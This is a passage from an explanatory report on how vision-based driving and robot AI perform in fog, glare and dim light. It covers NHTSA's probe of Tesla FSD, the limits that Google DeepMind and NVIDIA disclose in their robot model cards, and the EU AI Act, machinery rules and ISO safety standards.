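The public can't check how well the detection software works. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing the marked parts of its first response would help competitors and could let "nefarious actors" damage its brand. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla sought similar protection for its data on 22 reported incidents.

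### The warning's colour and sound

NHTSA states that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency has asked for the reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they must intervene. The electric vehicle news site Electrek (2026) describes the change as softening an alert that warns drivers when FSD can't see.

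The missing sound probably matters more than the colour, because a driver watching the road or a phone can miss a silent on-screen message of any colour. In the example above, a driver who glances at the screen every five seconds might not read the message until the 4.5 seconds have passed.

Tesla may have had a sensible reason for the change. As with the failure detectors for robot arms, people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false, and a loud chime at every patch of low sun might make drivers switch FSD off or ignore its warnings. A quiet message for mild degradation and a loud one for severe degradation would be a reasonable design, but whether Tesla had this in mind is not public. The change can't explain the fatal crash, which happened in 2023.

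False alarms are also a problem when the car responds to them by itself, because braking for a hazard that isn't there may surprise the driver behind. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

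On the same day, NHTSA asked Tesla how it had reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this had led FSD to miss more real hazards. Tesla could have raised the threshold for an alarm, which usually means more missed hazards, or trained the software on more examples of fog and glare, which can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. The agency therefore asked for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the software, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust.

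### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA documents including one titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the detection software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency has requested the related emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports. Tesla could postpone this and some other answers until 23 September.

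The text of the document is not public, and its title could refer to a conclusion, a proposal or a single incident. The title therefore doesn't show that Tesla knew it needed radar, although 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, suggests that it did.

According to 试驾备忘录, Elon Musk has repeatedly defended Tesla's use of cameras alone by saying that contradictory data from several sensors confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one sensor. Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but then dropped it, saying it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

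Adding a sensor can make a distance estimate worse. Suppose that in fog, the camera's estimate of the distance to a lorry is typically off by 4 metres and the radar's by 1 metre, and that the errors are independent. If the software weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, the combined estimate is typically off by about 0.97 metres, slightly better than radar alone. If it weights both equally, the combined estimate is off by about 2.1 metres, roughly twice the error of radar alone. Adding a sensor therefore reliably helps only if the software can estimate how accurate each sensor is at that moment. A car with radar would still need to detect that its cameras are impaired.

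Radar has its own weaknesses. A radar that can distinguish directions only to within 2 degrees can't separate objects less than 3.5 metres apart at a distance of 100 metres, so it may not show which lane a stopped car is in. It can also mistake a metal sign above the road for a vehicle. If the software brakes whenever either the cameras or the radar detects an obstacle, it will miss fewer obstacles but brake unnecessarily more often. If it brakes only when both detect one, the radar can't help when the cameras miss something.

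Radar can help because it fails under different conditions from cameras. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass fog droplets a hundredth of a millimetre across with little loss. It also emits its own signal, so a low sun doesn't blind it. Glare and fog impair the driver's eyes as well as the cameras, so the car may hand back control when the driver most needs its help.

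Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, shows shapes in much more detail than ordinary radar and works in complete darkness. But fog scatters its light much as it scatters visible light, so lidar helps less in fog than radar does. 试驾备忘录 reports that most leading Chinese carmakers combine several types of sensor, that lidar units now cost on the order of a thousand yuan, and that even cars priced around 100,000 yuan have them. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to lidar than it was in 2021.

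快科技 also reports that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. In a private message, Musk reportedly conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but thought that no satisfactory radar existed. If this account is right, the dispute was partly about the radar available at the time.

None of this establishes that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla may have better evidence. NHTSA has asked it for any validation work in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras, and for the greatest distance at which each version of the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. FSD V15, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed control for bad weather, and 试驾备忘录 mentions an owner's favourable report from fog. A single drive in unmeasured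 fog is little evidence of how often FSD fails in such conditions.

### What the manual and the advertising told drivers

NHTSA objected to Tesla's public messages in an email to the company on 14 May 2024, months before it opened the investigation. The agency attached the email to its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Tesla had told NHTSA that its owner's manual, the car's screen and a YouTube video all inform drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant. NHTSA wrote that Tesla had also reposted videos on X of people driving with their hands off the wheel. One such post, showing a driver who admitted to not watching the traffic, had 16 million views, about 75 times as many as the instructional video.

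The agency asked Tesla to make its messages consistent. In 2025, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to the company again. She noted that the owner's manuals require hands on the wheel and constant attention, and asked how Tesla reconciled this with its public statements. The letter of July 2026 listed 15 such statements. The table compares some of them with what Tesla had put in its manuals or told the agency.

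| Subject | Instructions and statements to NHTSA | Public statements by Tesla or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The driver must remain attentive at all times | "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Musk, to someone asking about texting while using FSD) |
| Hands | The driver must keep their hands on the wheel | A video of drivers moving the seat back until the wheel is out of reach |
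| Autonomy | The car is not autonomous | "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport in your own car" |
| Visibility | Tesla has software to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras | "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" (Musk, answering a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight) |

Three more of the 15 statements concern driving conditions. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", that it "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and that it works anywhere it is available, "not just on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions". The other 11 are about attention, safety or autonomy in general.

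A driver is likely to read "can operate in all conditions" to mean that FSD is safe in all conditions, but the crashes happened because it kept driving in conditions where it couldn't detect what was ahead. Some of these statements may still be literally true, since FSD may stay engaged in a snowstorm and may get through it. NHTSA has not ruled that any of them is false. It has asked Tesla whether each one matches what FSD can do and whether it implies more automation than the car has.

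The manual correctly tells drivers to stay attentive, but this doesn't help them decide when to stop using FSD. NHTSA wrote in its first letter that the drivers who crashed may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operating conditions (the "operational design domain"). To choose them, a driver would need to know how thick the fog can get, or how low the sun can be, before FSD stops detecting a car ahead. The manual passages that NHTSA cites are about the driver's hands and attention. The agency has now asked Tesla for all the written material it gives customers about FSD's limits in poor visibility, and for any research on whether customers understand them.

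## What developers tell users about limits: model cards and manuals

A company that puts a robot into a workshop needs to know the conditions in which the model stops working, information that Tesla drivers lacked. It would usually look in the model card, a short document in which the developer describes the model, its tests, its intended use and its known limits. A useful card would give the test conditions, the results in each condition, the known limits, the excluded uses and advice on safe operation. The cards that Google DeepMind and NVIDIA publish for their robot models are fairly clear about excluded uses, but offer only a few general warnings and almost no figures on dim light, noisy sensors and unfamiliar rooms.

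### Four cards to reach one list of limits

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is the model card for the planning VLM in the Gemini Robotics 2 family. Its known limitations section is one sentence referring readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model on which Google built ER 2. The same section in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers them to Gemini 3 Pro.

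The last card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), lists hallucinations, occasional slowness or timeouts, and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. None of the three general-purpose cards mentions dim images or sensor noise. The word "robots" appears only in "robots.txt", the file website owners use to keep automated crawlers away from certain pages.

Google wrote these limits with chatbots in mind, but some matter more for robots. A timeout delays a chatbot's answer, but if ER 2 is supervising an arm that moves at half a metre per second, the arm can travel up to 1.5 metres unsupervised during a three-second timeout. The Gemini 3 Pro card also lists possible degradation over long conversations as a main risk. A deployer would want to know whether the same decline occurs during robot tasks, which can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

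Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026), the card for the previous version, has the same gap. It too refers readers to a general-purpose model for its known limits.

The ER 2 card refers readers to the launch post for test results. In the post, Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 correctly sorts 57.4% of video frames into five levels of task progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Guessing would give 20% if the levels were equally common. The model also finds the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres to the cup. The post gives no separate figures for dim or noisy video, where accuracy could be lower and timing errors larger.

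The card is more specific about what users must not do. It rules out safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport, and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. This clearly excludes relying on ER 2 to give medication to a care home resident, but it's less clear whether it excludes a family's kitchen robot that carries hot pans.

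### What Google DeepMind tracked for On-Device 2

The smaller VLA in the same family runs on the robot itself, and Google gives it only to selected testers. The section on known limitations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is one sentence long. It describes the model as "limited in its ability to generalise to out of distribution tasks" and in controlling robots with many degrees of freedom (joints that can move independently).

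The card doesn't define "many", so someone deploying a two-armed robot with 14 joints can't tell whether it is within the limit. The card's warning about unfamiliar tasks also doesn't cover other out-of-distribution conditions, such as a familiar task under unfamiliar lighting.

Google DeepMind writes elsewhere in the card that it tracked collision rates, motion quality and "out-of-distribution robustness" for specific robots. It gives no figures for any of them. Selected testers may receive the figures privately, but other readers can't tell whether the success rate in an unfamiliar room is closer to 70% or 20%.

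The card does include success rates for learning to control new robots. With more hours of data per task, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a small arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. The previous model reached 6.7% and 33.3%. These figures help a deployer decide how much data to collect. They don't show what happens when the light changes afterwards, and the card doesn't give the number of trials.

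The card sensibly recommends several layers of protection: a reasoning model such as ER 2 to check whether an action makes sense, ordinary control software for balance, force and collision-free movement, and safety mechanisms built for the particular robot. But the ER 2 card rules out safety-critical use, so a deployer can treat ER 2 only as an extra layer. The other layers have to prevent injuries even when ER 2 fails to detect a person.

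ER 2 can halt a humanoid when someone comes near, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2 scored 93.0% on detecting people at a distance of one metre, according to test results in Google's launch material. Utomo (2026) reproduces these results in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article on the website of a company that sells AI customer-service agents.

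Utomo also found in Google's developer documentation that the version of ER 2 for live video accepts only one image per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second who is 2 metres away in one image can be 60 centimetres away in the next. A deployer who knows this can slow the robot down or add a separate proximity sensor, but the limit isn't in the model card.

The previous version, ER 1.6, shows why figures matter. Its April 2026 card described a "substantially improved capacity to adhere to physical safety constraints" without giving a number. In the July results that Utomo reproduces, ER 1.6 scored 47.2% on following safety instructions, compared with 97.9% for ER 2. The April tests may have been different, so the earlier statement isn't necessarily wrong, but readers couldn't tell from it that the model could fail more than half of such a test.

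### When lighting disappears into an average

Google DeepMind published more detail about an older VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a benchmark of 230 tasks on three kinds of robot. The researchers alternated the models on the same robot in the same workspace to reduce the effect of chance differences between robots and rooms. The scores below come from the model's product page. They appear to be for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, because the paper compares those three models only on that robot.

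| Condition | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Tasks and scenes like those in training | 0.83 |
| Changed appearance | 0.81 |
| Changed instruction | 0.76 |
| New task in a new environment | 0.70 |
| Changed movement, such as a new starting position or object | 0.54 |

The drop from 0.83 to 0.54 is the most useful information here because it suggests that objects of a different shape or in a different place should concern a deployer more than new wallpaper. This agrees with the LIBERO-Plus results for moved objects and starting poses.

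However, the categories probably contain tasks of unequal difficulty. A new task in a new environment changes the appearance, instruction and movement all at once, yet the robot scores higher on it than on tasks that change only the movement. The table therefore doesn't measure how much each change would lower the score on the same task.

The score for changed appearance combines lighting with backgrounds, textures and distracting objects. The published average of 0.81 is close to the 0.83 for familiar conditions, but it is compatible with either a serious weakness in dim light or none. For example, if lighting changes made up a tenth of these trials and the other changes had no effect, the score under changed light would be 0.63, because 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.81.

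A progress score also differs from a success rate because it gives credit for part of a task, which makes it good for comparing models on long tasks. If every step counts equally, a robot that always completes five of six steps and then drops the cup has a progress score of 0.83 and a success rate of zero. Deployers should look first at the success rates, which the report includes in an appendix.

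Google published success rates on 11 tasks for Gemini Robotics 2, the larger VLA released in July. According to Utomo, a humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of trials, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a five-fingered hand, the model succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. Success rates for the other three tasks with that hand ranged from 32% to 44%.

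The five-fingered hand averages 48.8% across five tasks, a figure that describes none of them well. The separate figures are much more useful to a deployer, who could respond to them by, for example, keeping objects off the floor. However, the published list breaks results down only by task and doesn't include results for the same tasks with half the lights off.

### NVIDIA's warnings about light

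NVIDIA describes its models' limits in separate documents called subcards. *GR00T-N1.5-3B*, the main card for a 2025 model, therefore has no list of limits and refers readers to the subcards. In the explainability subcard, which covers how the model works and where it may fail, NVIDIA warns about varying furniture, objects and lighting conditions. The *Explainability* page for the next version, GR00T N1.6, repeats the warning in the same words.

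This warning is better than none, since a deployer who reads it will at least think of testing at dusk, but it gives neither a light level nor a success rate. The suggested remedy also doesn't quite fit the problem. For poor performance in changing surroundings and light, NVIDIA recommends adding "dynamic obstacle scenarios" to the data and fine-tuning the model, but recordings of moving obstacles in a bright room would do little for a robot in a dark one.

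The page also has a "Yes" in the field for whether NVIDIA has verified that the model meets "prescribed quality standards", but doesn't name the standards. It lists what NVIDIA measures, including success rate, smooth movement and whether the robot hits other objects, but doesn't give the results.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 FAQ* for developers has the most practical advice. NVIDIA writes that VLMs can struggle with hard shadows and large shifts in hue, and that it hasn't released specific tests of lighting. It recommends recording 20 to 50 demonstrations under different lighting conditions and using colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of training images.

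The FAQ is unclear about whether the advised 20 to 50 demonstrations are the total or the number for each kind of light. If they are the total, a deployer covering five light levels has four to ten demonstrations of each. Extra demonstrations have a limited effect once the camera records too little. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations in dimmer light helped the image-only model at 40 lux but not at 20.

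Colour jitter can also make a robot worse at telling colours apart. In Watanabe and colleagues' tests, varying every colour property, including hue, left a robot guessing between a red and a blue ball. The deployer of a robot that has to sort objects by colour should therefore check which properties the jitter changes and retest the sorting afterwards.

Other answers in the FAQ are just as frank:

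- Success will probably drop significantly if an object's shape is very different from those in training.
- Large changes in viewpoint make simple tasks harder, and most public GR00T demonstrations keep the robot's head fairly still.
- The model has no memory of whether its previous attempt failed, so recovery has to come from suitable training data.
- No openly available VLA works perfectly on a new robot without fine-tuning.

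The remark about the head is especially useful to anyone who has watched a demonstration video, because most of those videos don't show the robot looking around while it works, as a deployer's robot might.

In its announcement of the same model, by contrast, NVIDIA calls GR00T N1.7 "factory-floor ready" and explains that commercial licensing allows companies to use it in production today. The license gives companies legal permission to use the model in a factory but doesn't show that it works in the factory's lighting. Someone who reads only the announcement could easily mistake that permission for evidence of performance.

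In a developer article, NVIDIA reports the model's results as improvements over N1.6, including 61% on the DROID-F6 benchmark and 2% on the Fractal benchmark. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting values. From a starting score of 20%, for example, a 61% improvement could mean a rise to 32%, or to 81% if NVIDIA means percentage points.

### Clearer limits for models with one job

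NVIDIA gives much clearer limits for some of its specialised models. One uses a simulated robot arm to imitate an ultrasound scan of the liver. NVIDIA (2025) writes that it "will only perform well in that singular environment", meaning the simulator that produced its training data. NVIDIA doesn't expect it to work with other robots, probes or phantoms (artificial bodies for practising scans). In the model card, NVIDIA lists unexpected torso positions and inconsistent camera placement as possible causes of error, and warns that the model could make unexpected movements in a new environment.

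A deployer can check every item on that list by looking at the equipment. The card also gives enough detail to calculate that the training data amounts to only about 47 minutes, from 400 simulated sweeps averaging 210 steps at 30 steps per second.

The card lists an "average success rate" of 83.8%. This is the share of predicted steps that fell within one centimetre of the recorded ones in 50 examples, not the share of scans that the robot completed. In an average sweep, about 34 of the 210 predicted steps would be off by more than a centimetre, and any of them might make a real scan fail.

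In its card for *GR00T-N1.6-Rheo-Sim-PushCart*, a model that pushes a cart in a simulated operating room, NVIDIA says it trained and tested the model only in that simulation and doesn't expect the model to generalise beyond it.

These limits are easy to state because the models have only run in simulation. The cards for models intended for real robots are less precise. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7* describes a model for surgical robots as "ready for commercial use" but not intended for clinical deployment, patient care or medical decisions. Both statements can be true, since a company may sell research tools, but a hospital buyer needs to read both. The card describes in detail 601 hours of training data from seven kinds of surgical robot, but gives no results.

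NVIDIA's *Explainability* page for the GR00T-H model comes closer to what a deployer needs. It lists conditions in which the model may perform worse: unfamiliar operating rooms, device configurations and imaging settings, rare procedures, and uncommon instruments. A surgeon could use this list to decide what to test. The page doesn't include the size of these effects, just as the general models' documentation doesn't include the size of the effect of lighting.

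The table compares five of these documents. "Functional safety" in the third row means protection that depends on a control system working correctly, such as an automatic stop when someone opens a gate.

| Document | Conditions tested | Results by condition | Known limits | Excluded uses | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 card | In the launch post | None for light or noise | Those of Gemini 3 Pro, three cards away | Safety-critical work | Use discretion in production and in public |
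| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 card | New scenes, instructions and actions | Only by robot and amount of data | Unfamiliar tasks, robots with many joints | Mobile and whole-body robots are out of scope | Several layers of safety |
| GR00T N1.6 explainability page | Not given | None | Changing surroundings and light, some robot types | Mission-critical uses that need functional safety | Add data and fine-tune |
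| GR00T N1.7 FAQ | No lighting tests released | None | Hard shadows, hue shifts, new viewpoints and shapes | None | 20–50 demonstrations in varied light |
| GR00T N1 ultrasound card | One simulator | 83.8% of steps within 1 cm | Any other environment, robot, probe or phantom | Anything but demonstration in the simulator | Test further for the intended use |

### Too many robots to test?

Neither company directly explains why its cards contain so few results, but their documents suggest two reasons. Google DeepMind tells potential testers that it hasn't tried its models on every type of robot, and makes them responsible for safe use. NVIDIA expects other companies to fine-tune its models, and tells them to run more tests with data from their own use case.

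A light limit in lux holds only for a particular camera and its settings, so developers have good reason not to publish a single limit for all robots. They can still publish the result for each robot they have tested and name the camera. Google already reports the *Gemini Robotics 1.5* results separately for each robot.

For ER 2, the argument is weaker, because a VLM that answers questions about images can be tested without a robot. In the results Utomo reproduces, ER 2 was 87.7% accurate at judging from an image whether a task had succeeded. Google could darken the same images to several levels, add realistic noise and rerun the test, much as Park and colleagues did for DarkQA. The results wouldn't apply exactly to every camera, but they would give deployers a starting point for their own tests.

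NVIDIA (2026) trained a model for one task, putting an apple on a plate, with one type of robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. NVIDIA evaluated the model on a real G1, but the model card gives no success rate. The variety of robots can't explain the omission, since the model uses only one type. Deployers also can't tell whether the 402 training demonstrations were enough. The FAQ recommends about 100 for simple tasks in a fixed location and more than 2,000 for complex humanoid tasks, such as picking items from shelves with a G1.

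The passages that NHTSA cites from Tesla's manuals give no limit for fog. Tesla builds the car, chooses the cameras and trains the model, so it could measure how well they work together in fog. A manual for a finished robot should be able to include limits that a general model card can't, because the manufacturer knows which camera the robot has and where it is mounted.

Fine-tuning is a better reason for caution. It can introduce new faults, such as confusing red and blue after colour jitter, which nobody writing the original model's card could have predicted. The company that does the fine-tuning knows its tasks and equipment and can describe them. For example, the page for *GR00T N1.7: bimanual YAM fine-tune on MolmoAct2 data* limits the intended use to research with one type of two-armed robot and three groups of tasks: moving blocks, packing boxes and plugging in charging cables.

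But a fine-tuned model can also inherit weaknesses from its original training, as Watanabe and colleagues suspect π0.5 did with colour. A small deployer would discover such a fault only by accident, whereas the developer could test for it once for everyone. NVIDIA could fine-tune GR00T as it recommends, run the same tasks under several lamps and publish the success rates. It says it hasn't "released" such tests, so we don't know whether it has run them.

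Developers may also have a commercial reason to publish little. In August 2026, Utomo looked for success rates by task from five robotics developers and found a full set of absolute figures only from Google DeepMind. Physical Intelligence showed results relative to a baseline, while Figure, Tesla and Unitree published none. The survey appears to cover mainly the companies' own announcements, so it would miss independent tests such as LIBERO-Plus.

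Google's openness drew some criticism. In an online discussion that Utomo quotes, one commenter cited the 36% figure for screwing in a light bulb as evidence that this type of model may be a dead end. A company that shows only a video of a successful attempt gives critics no such number, which puts more open companies at a disadvantage. Buyers can partly offset this by asking every supplier for success rates by task and light level before they sign a contract. Google DeepMind has already tracked On-Device 2's robustness to unfamiliar conditions, so a prospective deployer could start by asking for those figures.

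## What the law and safety standards require

No law yet requires developers to publish how well their robots work in dim light. The EU's AI Act will come closest, by requiring the manufacturers of some robots to state how accurate the AI is and which foreseeable circumstances could change that accuracy. These duties start in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither the Act nor the EU's machinery rules set a light level at which a robot must work.

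The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the provider of a finished robot is usually its manufacturer, even if another company developed the model. A deployer uses the system professionally. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt (Osborne Clarke, 2026), so a family with a kitchen robot has no deployer duties.

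### Which robots count as high-risk

The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. The AI in a robot normally has to meet two conditions to be high-risk:

- it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate, or is itself such a product
- the law for that product requires a third-party conformity assessment, which generally means that an independent body checks it

A robot can also be high-risk because of its use, for example if it evaluates workers' performance, but this concerns few robots.

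An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. One example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is a vision system that detects people near an industrial robot and stops it. Another is a system that decides where to spray a field, which can endanger anyone it fails to take into account, even if the manufacturer meant it only to save chemicals. The Commission counts false negatives as failures, so a system can qualify if missing an object would endanger people or property.

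The second condition excludes many robots. For most of them, the relevant product law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. According to a European Parliament summary, it requires third-party assessment for six categories of machinery. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and another is machines with such a system built in.

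Suppose a robot arm uses a conventional laser scanner to stop for people and a VLA only to move cups. The VLA could still make the arm knock a hot kettle onto someone, so it may well be a safety component under the AI Act. But the arm probably isn't on the Machinery Regulation's lists of machines that need closer checks, and if it isn't, the VLA isn't high-risk.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is also unclear what the term covers. It could cover any behaviour that a system has learned from data, or only systems that keep learning during use, which would exclude a VLM whose parameters stay fixed after training. A manufacturer that relies on such a VLM to detect people would need a third-party assessment under the broad reading but perhaps not under the narrow one.

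### What the manufacturer must declare

The European Commission's *Article 13* page shows the Act's current rules on instructions for use. For a high-risk system, the instructions must include:

- its intended purpose
- the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger people, including foreseeable misuse
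- specifications for the input data, when appropriate
- the human oversight it needs
- the hardware, maintenance and software updates it needs

Dim light belongs on such a list, because tests such as DarkQA and LIBERO-Cross make it hard for a provider to argue that its effect was unforeseeable. The specifications for input data could also include a minimum light level and the camera's exposure settings.

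Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require a separate success rate for each condition that affects performance. A provider could report a 95% success rate measured in a bright laboratory and add that dim light may reduce it. A regulator might find this too vague, because the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". But until a regulator or court decides such a case, deployers may receive a warning that doesn't tell them whether to expect a success rate of 90% or 10% in dim light.

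The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical threshold. It also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which they may achieve through backups and fail-safe plans. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these rules in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

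Article 15 also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it doesn't explicitly require consistency across different conditions. The provider may be in breach if a software update makes a robot worse at detecting bags at night. If the robot was equally bad at this from the first day, compliance depends on whether that level of performance was ever "appropriate". The standard is probably higher for a robot that carries boiling soup than for one that carries towels.

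### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

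Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as they control that data. A robot's input data includes camera images, and a deployer that controls the lighting partly controls those images. A deployer that dims the lights to save electricity might therefore be in breach, though this reading is untested.

### The Digital Omnibus: later dates and a separate route for machinery

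The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The table shows the dates that matter for robots.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | unchanged |
| AI Act duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
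| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | none planned | by 2 August 2028 |

The last row follows from the Omnibus, which moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list for which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Articles 13, 15 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness, instructions, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

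Article 26, which sets out the deployer duties described above, isn't on the list of rules to carry over. A hospital will still have those duties for a surgical robot with high-risk AI, because the robot is a medical device and the whole Act still applies to medical devices. It won't have them for a high-risk delivery robot, which is machinery, unless lawmakers add them elsewhere.

The list also omits a rule for companies that build on someone else's AI. Under Article 25, if a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". Most model cards don't give robot manufacturers this information. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Google DeepMind might have met this condition by excluding safety-critical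 work in the card for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

Older designs also get a grace period. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a surgical robot in July 2028, it can generally keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the robot's VLA with a newer version would count as a significant design change. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

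### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to machinery whether or not the AI in it is high-risk. A machine must be safe when people use it as intended "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". Hospitals dim their corridors at night, so the manufacturer of a hospital robot must account for dim light even if its brochure shows the robot only in a bright ward.

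The regulation requires the manufacturer to first make the design as safe as possible, then add safeguards such as a protective stop, and finally warn users about the risks that remain (residual risks). A label that prohibits use in the dark therefore can't replace a lamp or a laser scanner that the manufacturer could reasonably have fitted.

The instructions must be clear and in a language that users easily understand. They can be digital if users can print them, but a buyer who asks for a paper copy when buying the machine must get one free within a month. If non-professionals might use the machine, the essential safety information must still come on paper.

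The regulation also requires that neither errors in a control system's logic nor a lost network connection lead to hazardous situations. The second requirement matters for robots whose model runs in a data centre. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. If a camera and a VLM perform a safety function, the light level below which they miss people is such a limit. This requirement is the firmest basis in EU law for expecting a manufacturer to have tested its robot in the dark, although the regulation doesn't mention such a test.

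For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, there are three further requirements:

- the machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space"
- the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year
- it must be possible to correct the machine at all times

The first is awkward for a robot marketed as able to attempt whatever its user asks. Conventional software can keep an arm inside a box of a certain size, but it can't easily determine whether moving a knife is part of "tidying up". A manufacturer could define the task as a list of permitted objects and actions, but the robot would lose some of the flexibility that made a VLA attractive.

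Human supervision can only partly make up for unreliable perception. Under the regulation, manufacturers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so a design that relies on a nurse to watch a robot's camera feed all night would be hard to defend.

### What the ISO standards add

Laws of this kind leave most technical detail to voluntary standards. If the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

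ISO 10218:2025 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that build robots, and Part 2 is for those that install them in a workplace. The standard sets how reliable safety functions such as a protective stop must be. A common level for robots, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a laser scanner from the failure rates of its parts. They have no comparable method for a VLM, which can miss a person even when every part works. ER 2 scored 93.0% at detecting people, which isn't directly comparable because it doesn't count failures per hour, but it suggests that the model falls far short of performance level d.

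ISO 13482 is more relevant to robots in hospitals and homes. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and devices that help people walk, and it includes hazards from wrong autonomous decisions. ISO has been preparing a new edition for service robots in general, including professional ones. A buyer should therefore ask which edition a certificate refers to and whether the certificate covers the job the robot will do.

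ISO 21448, published in 2022, fits the problem of dim light best, but it applies to road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a camera and software with no faults may still fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun. Developers identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system in them, and then search for hazardous conditions they haven't thought of. They can respond by improving the sensors or by restricting where the vehicle operates. Robot manufacturers could use the same method, but ISO 21448 doesn't require them to.

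Humanoids need a standard of their own because a protective stop that cuts the power makes them fall over. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that have to balance actively. It was still an early draft in 2025, and ISO standards often take about three years to complete. A reader who sees a humanoid described as "certified" therefore needs to ask which standard the certifier used.

### Failure to warn in the United States

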